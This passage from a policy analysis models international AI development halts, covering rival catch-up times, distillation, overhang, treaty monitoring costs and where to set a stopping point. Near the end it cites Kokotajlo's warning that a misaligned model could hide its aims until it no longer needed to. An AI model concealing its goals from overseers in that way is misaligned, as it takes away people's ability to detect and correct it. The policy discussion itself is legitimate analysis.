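In the six-month example, a is a fifth of the leader's old speed, so a leader that slows to half speed stays ahead. But the gap eventually shrinks to about 2.2 months of progress at the old speed. If the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in about seven months, compared with twelve if the leader had halted without slowing first. If the leader instead slowed to a quarter of its old speed, a later halt would eventually let the follower catch up in less than two months. A leader that slows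 to a tenth is overtaken after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had stopped.

So a leader can stay ahead and still lose most of the time it would have to respond to a rival. In Gan's fuller version, a leader that normally puts half its computing into capability research could cut that to 0.86 per cent and stay ahead under his square-root rule, though with almost no margin. If it kept 5 per cent, the follower would always be at least four and a half months from drawing level. These figures are low because they assume a weak follower. If the follower could keep pace without copying, the leader would have to keep about 25 per cent of its computing on capability research to meet the same condition.

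The resting point also lets us check Anthropic's claim that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip controls. If such measures halved δ while the leader kept running at full speed, the resting gap in the six-month example would double to twelve months. That makes the low end of Anthropic's range plausible, but the gap would take about ten months to widen halfway to its new level.

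### How much followers depend on copying

The catch-up time depends mostly on s, and the evidence on s is indirect.

A second guess lends some support to Gan's diffusion share of 80 per cent. In a September 2026 sketch of how an American president might handle an AI emergency, China is about six months behind the US frontier, and eight to ten months behind the level of Claude Mythos Preview once China's slower build-up of chips is counted. The sketch's guess is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped. With a six-month lead, the formula gives a diffusion share of 68 to 87 per cent. If the true lead is nine months, though, a catch-up time of twelve months implies only about 45 per cent.

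The argument for a slower catch-up is that distillation would no longer be possible and there would be no American progress to observe. That is true once the follower has caught up, but until then it can keep distilling the halted model for as long as the company sells access to it. To stop this sooner, the leader would have to withdraw the model or block the copiers. Gan calculates that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen a twelve-month catch-up to 14.9 months.

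Distillation happens on a large scale, as Alibaba's campaign against Anthropic's models shows. Anthropic's paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who says Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own data pipelines, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that calls it the "back door" on which those labs depend. But Anthropic sells the models that others copy and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in making that dependence look large. Its paper also credits smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres with keeping Chinese labs close. Gan's formula counts these towards a, the follower's own research, and they do not shrink as the gap closes.

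Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm, thinks distillation is only part of the explanation. It says Chinese labs also have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models, and that distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch from a strong base model to a near-frontier one. If that is right, it would cast doubt on the assumption in Gan's formula that copying helps least when the follower has nearly caught up. If copying kept helping at full strength until the end, the follower would keep its old speed and the catch-up time would equal the raw lead.

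Spending on computing provides a rough check that doesn't rely on testimony about distillation. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Under Gan's square-root rule, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing does research at about 32 per cent of the leader's speed. If it still stays six months behind, the other 68 per cent of its progress must come from somewhere else, and it would take about ten months to catch up once the leader stopped. If research speed were proportional to computing, the company's own work would supply only 10 per cent, and catching up would take about 15 months.

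This check attributes to copying everything that chips can't explain. Some of that is surely due to good engineering, so ten months is probably a little too long for the square-root case. Gan's follower does as much research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing would support, which seems too little for the best-funded Chinese groups.

Published weights and methods also help newcomers catch up quickly. Willison (2025) quotes an assessment that many Chinese companies needed only about six months to come close to the best open models, and that some began work on base models only after DeepSeek's success. So stopping distillation alone would not reduce δ to zero.

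### If followers need little help

The opposite view is that China's labs could do most of this on their own. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which predates its proposals on pacing, explained why China might be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's computing. Individual projects train models, and both countries spread their chips over many companies. By its estimate, Google, probably the American company with the most chips, had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If the Chinese government pooled its country's chips better than the Americans did, one Chinese project could catch up or even lead. A long American halt might give China the opportunity to do that.

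In the formula, this view means a large a and a small s. As s falls towards zero, −ln(1 − s)/s falls towards 1 and the halted leader's advantage disappears. In his fuller version, Gan varies the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion, keeping the lead at six months. The catch-up time is 12 months when that share is 81 per cent, 9.1 months at 61 per cent, 7.6 at 41 per cent and 6 at zero.

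The follower may catch up in less time than the length of the lead. In Gan's model, a follower without any diffusion can stay six months behind with half the leader's computing, since that is what the leader had six months earlier. If the follower instead has as much computing as the leader has now, it catches up in 4.4 months, because it makes the same progress with twice the computing.

The simple formula gives the catch-up time for other leads:

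| Raw lead | No copying | Half of progress from copying | Four fifths from copying | Nine tenths from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months | 26 months |

How much of the follower's progress comes from copying also affects which countermeasures gain more time. For small changes, Gan shows that slowing the follower's own research gains months in proportion to the raw lead, while slowing diffusion gains months in proportion to the catch-up time minus the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If copying supplies only half the follower's progress, a 10 per cent cut in its own research speed still adds about 0.6 months, but a 10 per cent cut in diffusion adds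 only about 0.2. So if followers rely little on copying, chip controls do more than measures against distillation. But under the square-root rule, cutting research speed by 10 per cent requires a 19 per cent cut in chips.

None of these figures accounts for theft of the weights. The formula treats diffusion as steady, so the risk of theft has to be considered separately, as the chance that the catch-up time is zero.

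If all the leading American companies halt in December 2026 with a seven-month lead, and the copying share is between a half and four fifths, the best Chinese group would take 10 to 14 months to catch up. A careful evaluator would plan on seven months, because catching up would take that long if copying matters less than Anthropic claims, and because the follower will have closed most of the gap well before it catches up. If only one American company halts, three months is a generous estimate of how long its rivals would need.

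## Judging what builds up during a halt

The breakout and catch-up times in the last two sections mostly apply to the first day of a halt. Both get shorter afterwards if chips, methods and data keep accumulating while the models do not improve. This stock is the overhang. Developers can use it all at once when the halt ends, and a cheater can use it in secret before then.

Chips are the easiest part of the buildup to count. A ban on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips or companies from installing them to serve customers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that installed computing doubles every six months, so there is four times as much after a year and sixteen times as much after two. Long construction times make such growth hard to stop quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of about two years for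 a major upgrade to a chip factory and four to five for Hyperion, a data centre that Meta expects to finish in 2029 or 2030. Much of the equipment due in the first two years of a halt is therefore on order before the halt begins.

Methods accumulate less visibly. A better architecture or training technique gives the same capability with less computing, and people can look for one by experimenting on small models that no ban covers. They can also find better ways to use finished models.

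Data and tooling include practice environments and the software for running experiments. In a 2023 comment on the LessWrong post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader predicted that during a pause people would build shared simulators, marketplaces for small models that developers can combine, and cloud services that use AI to improve other AI. All of this would be legal under a limit on model size and would help the first large model built afterwards, though nobody has measured by how much.

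### The dispute of 2023

Supporters of a pause disagreed in 2023 about when it should start. Some wanted an unconditional pause, such as a ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Others wanted a conditional one, which would begin only when a model showed dangerous abilities in standard tests. One argument for the conditional version was overhang, since an early ban gives chips and methods more years to pile up.

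AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training would cause rapid progress later only if the cap either ends suddenly or is evaded, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been without the cap. A court ruling or a shock from a foreign rival could end a cap overnight, whereas a ceiling that rises in steps would release the overhang gradually. AI Impacts expects progress to catch up only partly with the earlier trend, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next. A very large run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size the year before.

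*Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, replies to the objection. It argues that a pause directly delays dangerous AI, so anyone who claims that a side effect outweighs this delay should show it for the proposal at hand. It then argues that every input to AI progress responds to demand. A pause would reduce investment in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field, so all of these would lag behind where they would otherwise have been. The post adds that even a large overhang would do harm only if developers could use it up within months.

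One reader answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. If Nvidia releases three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing at the end. If algorithms improve equally fast, the factor is 4,096, and if budgets also double every year, it is about 32,000. The calculation is an upper limit at best, since it assumes a new chip generation every year and a developer able to use a run 32,000 times larger at the first attempt. Another reader argued more convincingly that the demand argument works for a thorough pause on AI research, but guessed that 90 per cent of the overhang problem remains if only the largest training runs stop.

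Much also depends on how valuable a month of work is at different stages. Suppose a one-year halt adds twelve months of work with today's models, but the overhang later removes six months from the stretch just before the threshold. The halt is then worthwhile only if a month now is worth more than half as much as a month near the threshold. Anyone who shares Amodei's view that early models taught researchers little would doubt that this condition held, at least for a halt in 2023.

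Past technologies offer little help in judging what builds up during a halt. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, from AI Impacts, reports a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a rapid return to trend. The closest match was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once jet-powered cars appeared, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite regain the old trend.

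The researcher suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Investors and talented people leave a field that looks blocked. Companies that make the inputs also lose a customer, which matters more for AI chips than it did for jet engines, since racing cars were never a significant market for jet engines.

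I would be wary of reading too much into a failed search, though, because people have seldom stopped a valuable technology from outside. Readers of the post offered the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counter-example. The treaties limited warships, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly once the war came. The researcher replied that the tonnage data are unreliable and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. That is a fair objection to treating the episode as catch-up growth, but the episode still shows that a limit on one input leaves people free to improve the others.

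### What has changed since then

The argument that a halt would reduce demand for chips is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. Companies now earn large sums from models they have already trained, so they would still have good reasons to buy more chips if training bigger models were banned. The argument would be stronger for a halt broad enough to damage the industry's prospects, because investors are paying for many data centres in the expectation of stronger models.

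The early debate on overhang was mostly about a burst of progress after the rules lapse. Later work looks at the halt itself, because a government deciding whether to sign an agreement also needs to know whether it will still have time to react if the other side cheats in the second or third year.

### The agreement clock

In Gan's example, two rival countries agree to a 36-month halt. The leader is at the Automated Coder milestone, the follower is six months behind, and both continue safety research. Inspectors would see the same gap in capability throughout. But chips keep doubling every six months, and under Gan's square-root rule this doubles the speed of a country's own research every year.

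By the catch-up calculation from the last section, a follower that secretly breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frozen leader. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two. The time falls by less than half each year because some of the follower's progress comes from copying, which extra chips do not speed up in this model.

The response window is the time the leader has to detect a secret advance and respond to it. Gan defines it as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. An inspection system that finds cheating within ten months is good enough at first, but a year into the halt, the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time anyone noticed.

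Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Monitoring costs money, and in his model it detects a secret programme at a random time, which comes sooner on average when spending is higher.

- **Deterrence sets a minimum.** Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1 if both race. If the leader catches the cheater in time, it restarts and both end up in the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of escape is at most (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1), or 68 per cent. With a 12-month window this takes enough monitoring to find a violation about once every 31 months on average. With a six-month window it takes twice as much.
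- **Willingness to pay sets a maximum.** Each country gains 1.5 from an agreement compared with a race, so it will spend no more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough to find a violation about once every 18 months.

The minimum and the maximum meet when the follower's catch-up time is 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Catch-up time shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the halt. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country, so cooperation can no longer be sustained.

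This tests whether both sides want to stay in the agreement, and is a poor measure of safety. Under the minimum monitoring, a follower that cheats on the first day still has a 68 per cent chance of catching up before anyone finds out. To cut that to 10 per cent, the two countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for. A government whose main fear is a runaway would want the stricter standard.

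The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Copying supplies 41 per cent of the follower's progress at first, down from 81 | 2.5 |
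| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a 6-month lead is decisive | never |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. When it costs half as much, cooperation lasts until the time left in the halt is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. From then on, a cheater can no longer draw level before the scheduled restart.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader and lets inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month halt from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk that the game assigns to cooperation. This makes the agreement worth more and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

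It is uncertain how much safety knowledge a halt adds. Gan's simulation gives an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 7 per cent after a two-year mutual halt. These figures assume that researchers learn at a steady rate whatever models they have to study, and Gan chose that rate to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project. They also assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until the second finishes, the risk after a two-year halt is 79 per cent. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, gives a reason to doubt the steady learning rate. It argues that safety research done from theory, without powerful models to test ideas on, had achieved very little and may have misled people.

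Equal rivals have less time because neither has a lead to protect it. If both stop at the same level, a cheater is ahead at once, so Gan has to assume how large a lead is decisive. Rivals can also be close in chips alone. The last section's follower with as many chips as the leader and no copying catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement with that follower could not start at the full price of monitoring, but it could at half the price. The last section's cautious planning figure is that the best Chinese group would catch up in seven months, which is barely above the critical window. At Gan's prices, an agreement with that group would stop being worth its monitoring within weeks.

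Month 18.9 is not a reliable estimate of how long a treaty would last, because it comes from a single paper by the economist Gan, who calls its inputs illustrative. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he also chose the price of monitoring himself. The paper treats a country as beaten once its rival passes the level at which that country froze its AI. Yet in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first.

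The dates also change when Gan uses the risks from his own simulation. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the agreement lasts barely a day or two, because there is less to gain from cooperating. The direction of the effect is much more robust than the dates. As long as chips accumulate and the permitted models stay the same, a secret programme takes less time to finish the later it starts.

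### Less computing for the same capability

Gan's clock counts chips but leaves out better methods, which are central to a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would already cover DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

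Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors trying to keep a capability out of reach would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, and about 240 times smaller after five years. The treaty's threshold for banning a training run is 100 times its threshold for monitoring one, so a capability that needs a run just large enough to be banned today would need only an unmonitored run in a little over four years. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

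Progress in methods is also uneven. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors could have almost no warning of another such discovery during a halt.

If chips quadruple each year and better methods triple what each chip can do, usable computing grows roughly twelvefold a year and doubles about every 3.3 months. That is close to Gan's case in which chips double every three months and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9. The comparison is loose, because efficiency gains in training runs do not carry over fully to the many small experiments in research. Methods would probably also improve more slowly in a halt, since some improvements help only at larger scale, as AI Impacts points out. But growth in chips and improvement in methods both shorten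 the time available, and both can continue under a ban on large training runs.

### What else a long halt has to cap

Gan's paper includes a formula for equal rivals that can show how breakout time changes during a halt. Suppose a cheater has the leader's models and as many chips as the leader. If the threshold was D months of ordinary progress away when the halt began, then after d months the cheater needs

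12 × log₂[1 + (2^(D/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months.

The formula holds no matter how steeply better models speed up research, but it relies on the square-root rule and on chips doubling every six months. Applying it to distances of two or three years also assumes that the rule already holds for today's models.

| Distance on the first day | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | With chips and methods frozen from the first day |
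|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 10 months | 6 months | 7 weeks | 52 months |
| 36 months | 26 months | 18 months | 11 months | 3 months | 121 months |

Without a halt, a distance of 36 months would shrink to 24 after a year. A halt that leaves chips alone would keep it at 26, which protects only two months of breakout time, though it also gives a year for safety research and diplomacy. After three years, the distance would be 11 months with that halt and zero without it. The last column is larger than the starting distance because ordinary progress relies on a growing stock of chips, and a cheater under a freeze would not have that growth. The exact figures are very uncertain, but the difference between the columns is large enough to matter. For a halt of a few months, a ban on large training runs with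 good monitoring may be enough. A halt of several years also needs limits on chips and methods.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas, export controls, and devices built into chips that limit how much training they can do. A quota is the most direct way to keep the stock of chips from growing, and lost time is hard to make up afterwards because chip factories take a long time to build. But a quota would be very expensive, because the same chips serve the customers of existing models. It would raise prices for those customers and delay benefits that don't depend on more capable AI. It would also set the whole chip industry against the halt.

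Scher and colleagues would instead let companies keep their chips but place every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, which risks exposing commercial and military secrets. This keeps the chips useful, but the halt then depends on the inspectors staying, because a government that expels them still has the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that such a government might break out of the halt quickly, whereas if the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, a cheater could need a decade or more to rebuild them.

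**Methods.** Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also confirm that mid-sized training runs use only approved methods. The ban would restrict science, which they say is normally a bad idea, and governments would have to monitor individual scientists. It would also be hard to define, since much safety research uses the same techniques as capabilities research, and hard to enforce, since a small team working on paper is far easier to hide than a data centre.

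A government that will not restrict research has to keep lowering the permitted size of training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, based on how little computing a model needs to match earlier results on broad tests. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its computing thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. Lowering the limit would cause little difficulty in the first year or two. Later, universities and small companies would need permission for work that used to be unrestricted, and the number of sites to inspect would keep growing.

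Data and tooling are the least promising target for restrictions. Simulators, datasets and testing software are ordinary products with many harmless uses, and a ban on them would be costly and easy to evade. It makes more sense to assume they will improve and leave a wider safety margin.

Whether even these limits are enough depends on how capable the permitted models are. If a model can already do much of the work of AI research, a cheater can make progress by running copies of it, without a large training run. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this much more invasive and see it as a reason to halt before such models exist.

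## Choosing the point at which to stop

If the permitted models can already do AI research, a halt has to control how people use them as well as how developers train new ones. That is one reason to stop early, but proponents of slowdowns disagree about how much it should count. Scher and colleagues would stop at or below today's level. Under a long-term plan from the AI Futures Project, development would continue until AI matches the best human experts and stop there in the mid-2030s.

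### The argument against a late halt

The argument runs like this:

1. Whatever level the leader stops at, other developers reach it.
2. Progress speeds up near the dangerous threshold, so the last stretch takes the least time.
3. Halts end, or somebody breaks them.
4. A halt just below the threshold therefore leaves many actors one short step from a runaway.

The claim that others catch up during a halt is well supported, provided the halt lasts long enough. The best Chinese group would probably need 10 to 14 months to catch up with halted American companies, so a three-month halt would end well before then. Theft could remove the delay altogether. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined government, and that China could obtain superhuman AI right after those companies build it. A treaty could try to hold the followers below the leader's level,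 but the followers would then have little reason to sign.

The evidence that halts fail comes mostly from arms control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the long-term plan, cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026. By the same account, the Iran deal barely lasted two years. Domestic bans tend to last longer. A halt between rivals would probably last years rather than generations.

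The speed-up is the least certain part, since Davidson and others doubt that full automation would make progress accelerate for long. Calculating the time left with and without the speed-up shows how much depends on it.

### The time each stopping point leaves

The table uses the last section's formula for equal rivals to show how many months a cheater with the leader's models, methods and chips would need to reach top-expert-dominating AI. On Gan's 18-month scale, stopping a year before the Automated Coder leaves 30 months of ordinary progress, and stopping at the halfway mark leaves 2.9 months.

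| Where development stops | Cheating starts at once | After a 12-month halt | After a 24-month halt | Chips frozen from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year before the Automated Coder | 30 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 81 |
| At the Automated Coder | 18 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 32 |
| Halfway beyond it | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Halfway beyond it, if better models did not speed up research | 6.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 |

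These are calculations from Gan's illustrative inputs, not results from his papers, and the 18-month figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table overstates the time left before a runaway, because models at the halfway mark may already be able to improve themselves.

A halt at the halfway mark leaves too little time for almost any response. The September 2026 sketch of a presidential emergency allows two to four weeks to reach a first deal with China, which would then give negotiators about three months to reach a better one. A cheater who needed 2.9 months could finish before the first deal ran out. A full treaty takes much longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

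The last row of the table drops the tenfold rise in research productivity but keeps the 18 months. The halfway halt then leaves 6.8 months, so the speed-up removes more than half of the time that would otherwise be left. The speed-up doesn't change the first two rows, because it affects only how the 18 months divide between the early and late parts of the scale. For someone who would stop on a fixed date, a month of waiting uses up a month of distance with or without it. The speed-up matters most to people who want to go past the Automated Coder and stop at a later level, because they would reach that level with far less time left than their position on the scale suggests.

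The speed-up also increases the share of the remaining time lost by misjudging the level. If development stops a tenth of the scale too late because tests underrated the models, the error with the speed-up cuts the remaining time by a third, from 18 months to 12 at the Automated Coder and from 2.9 to 2.0 at the halfway mark. Without the speed-up, the same error would cut it only from 18 months to 15 at the Automated Coder and from 6.8 to 5.2 at the halfway mark.

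The table overstates the advantage of early halts in one respect, because they start sooner and have to last longer. One year after a halfway halt begins, a halt at the Automated Coder would already have run for 27 months, and a halt a year before it for 39. If chips had kept accumulating, the cheater would then need 1.5 months to break out under the halfway halt, 5.6 under the halt at the Automated Coder and 6.9 under the earliest one. Halting a year before the Automated Coder rather than at it adds only about a month of breakout time on that day, though it also gives an extra year for safety work.

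Freezing chips makes the early halts far more valuable, as the last column shows. It adds almost nothing to the value of a halt at the halfway mark, because a cheater that close hardly needs new chips. A government that expects to control chips therefore gains a lot by stopping early, but it can't rely on those controls to make up for stopping late.

### How many actors hold the permitted models

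The danger also grows with the number of groups that could break out. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n groups. That is 18 per cent for ten groups and 64 per cent for fifty. Ten groups could be five companies in each of two countries. Fifty is plausible only if somebody publishes the weights, and even then many groups that download them would have too few chips to get far.

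The 2 per cent figure is invented, and real groups would not act independently. A crisis over Taiwan could tempt several of them at once, while in a quiet year they might all behave. Still, the calculation shows that the more groups there are, the safer each one has to be. To keep the total risk at 10 per cent a year, each of ten groups would have to stay near 1 per cent, and each of fifty near 0.2 per cent.

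The risk depends on both the stopping point and the number of groups. Suppose that 2 per cent is instead the yearly chance that a group tries, and that inspectors find a secret programme at a random time, after a year on average. If the halt has already lasted 12 months, an attempt with the leader's chips has an 18 per cent chance of finishing undetected when development stopped a year before the Automated Coder, 39 per cent when it stopped at the Automated Coder, and 88 per cent when it stopped halfway beyond it. With ten groups, the yearly chance that one succeeds is then about 3.5, 7.6 and 16 per cent respectively. Fifty groups a year short of the Automated Coder would be about as dangerous as ten at the halfway mark.

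An early halt also leaves smaller groups further from the threshold. Under Gan's square-root rule, a group with a tenth of the leader's chips that started a year into the halt would need 37 months to reach the threshold if the halt came at the earliest point, 24 months if it came at the Automated Coder, and about four and a half months if it came at the halfway mark. These figures assume that the group's chip supply grows as fast as the leader's, so a group that had to hide would probably take longer.

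### The argument for waiting

The AI Futures Project favours slowing late partly because stronger AI could help with safety research. It also thinks that moving too quickly is most dangerous close to the end, and it criticises a fixed cap on research computing because the cap would add most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still low.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns the same idea into a model with two phases. In the first, before a powerful system exists, safety researchers can study only weaker ones. In the second, they can test the system itself and use its help. Bostrom assumes that safety progress in the second phase is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, back at its earlier pace for several years and very slow after that. Under many of the model's settings, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once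 the system is ready. In some scenarios, it is also best to hurry through the first phase.

Bostrom chose those rates of progress, and he counts only the interests of people alive today. On his simplest assumptions, successful superintelligence raises average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400, so launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below about 33 per cent. In a note on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside which timing would minimise existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

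A more important limitation for choosing where to halt is that a single decision-maker controls the launch in these models. Bostrom treats dangers such as new bioweapons or a major war as a possible rise in the ordinary death rate, and gives them as a reason to keep the pause short. His results therefore support a brief pause by a developer that can guard its system, but only weakly support a halt of several years at that level when many groups have the system.

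Scher and colleagues doubt that people can rely on AI for alignment research. Either the early systems must already be aligned, which is the problem they are meant to solve, or people must get useful work out of misaligned ones. The first systems may also be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and building stronger ones adds to the danger. Kokotajlo is more hopeful. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he says a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but a very large number of honest, human-level AI researchers might finish in a few years. He also warns that a misaligned model could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. So the prospect of stronger models is a reason to delay stopping only if people can tell which models to trust.

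### Whether late time is worth more

Gan's model gives a rough way to test the claim that slowing down helps most near the end. He takes from the AI Futures Project a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe for a full-speed run from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. He assumes that three quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the second half of the scale. Together, these figures imply a risk of roughly 2 per cent a month for the first 15 months and 30 per cent a month for the last three, which seems a strong reason to slow late.

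But in Gan's model, half of the danger comes from having powerful AI systems in use and half from training stronger ones, and a halt removes only the training half while it lasts. With one developer, no rival, and no growth in chips during the halt, a one-year halt at the Automated Coder lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, which is the target Gan fitted his model to meet. The same halt at the halfway mark lowers it only to 67 per cent, because the systems in use remain dangerous throughout that year and the knowledge gained arrives too late to protect the first half of the run.

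Supporters of waiting reject Gan's steady rate of safety learning. For the late year to reduce risk as much as the early one, researchers would have to learn about four times as fast at the halfway mark. If having the models in use carried no risk in itself, about twice as fast would be enough. Amodei's comparison of early models with bacteria suggests that the gain from 2023 to 2026 was larger than that. It is much less clear whether the next stretch would bring a similar gain, and nobody has measured it.

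Slowing late is less attractive when a rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* compares several rules for the leading country while the follower develops at full speed. A cap on monthly risk and a rule that only older models may help with research both lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's. Both rules slow the leader late in the run, so the follower can catch up when capability is already high. Rules that reserve some of the leader's computing for other uses spread the delay over the whole run.

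The AI Futures Project concedes part of this when protection against theft and distillation is weak. It adds that a country that slows development while improving its security might even have a larger lead when AI reaches superhuman levels than one that races.

Suppose a country's lead lets it slow down for a fixed number of months, and a month at a high capability level is worth k months at a lower one. Waiting for the higher level is better only if the chance that a rival steals the stronger model and wipes out the lead is below 1 − 1/k. This limit is 50 per cent if late months are worth twice as much as early ones, and 17 per cent if they are worth a fifth more. This limit is too high, because theft would also leave the rival with a more dangerous model.

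### Benefits and political will

The September sketch says it was good that nobody paused AI between 2022 and 2025, because the benefits were real and people gained experience that may help with alignment. It also says we are now close to the point where further progress brings too much risk for what it teaches. That seems a reasonable reading of the record. It counts against the pauses proposed in 2023, but it gives little support to waiting much longer to stop.

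A halt today would still give up the benefits of stronger models, which may be enormous. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. But existing AI would remain in use, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that even with capability frozen at the 2026 level, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

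The lack of political will is a more immediate objection. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty does not have enough support, and have drafted a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. Support may grow later, for a reason given in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, thinks that people today have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but that close to the threshold they will only have to look at what existing systems can do.

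Ord's argument depends on progress being gradual. If progress turns sharply upward, he expects the first company to reach that point to gain a lead of many effective years. People might then see the danger clearly only when a few months remained, so the speed-up that makes a late halt dangerous would also leave less time to build support. The AI Futures Project worries that a plan to wait for the Automated Coder might never take effect. A government could change its mind, or people might not agree that the milestone had been reached until AI had passed more dangerous ones. It also thinks that early restraint makes later restraint easier by setting a precedent and giving officials practice.

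### Where existing proposals would stop

| Proposal | Stopping level | Length | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Now, with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Possibly decades | Stay in use |
| Pause modelled on the Iran deal | At least two to three years short of dangerous AI | No fixed end | Owners delete the strongest |
| AI Futures Project, for the US alone | Hard slowing from roughly the Automated Coder | About a year of room before China catches up | Stay in use |
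| Plan A, an international agreement | Level of the top human experts, in 2035 | Until 2040, or longer if necessary | Stay in use |
| Bostrom | Once AGI is ready, before full deployment | Often months to a few years | Stay in use |

Scher and colleagues want to stop now because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also expect monitoring to get harder, because chips will spread and governments may build secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet. Their treaty would require the most restraint while the danger is least visible, and a ban on research would sacrifice a great deal if dangerous models turn out to be far off.

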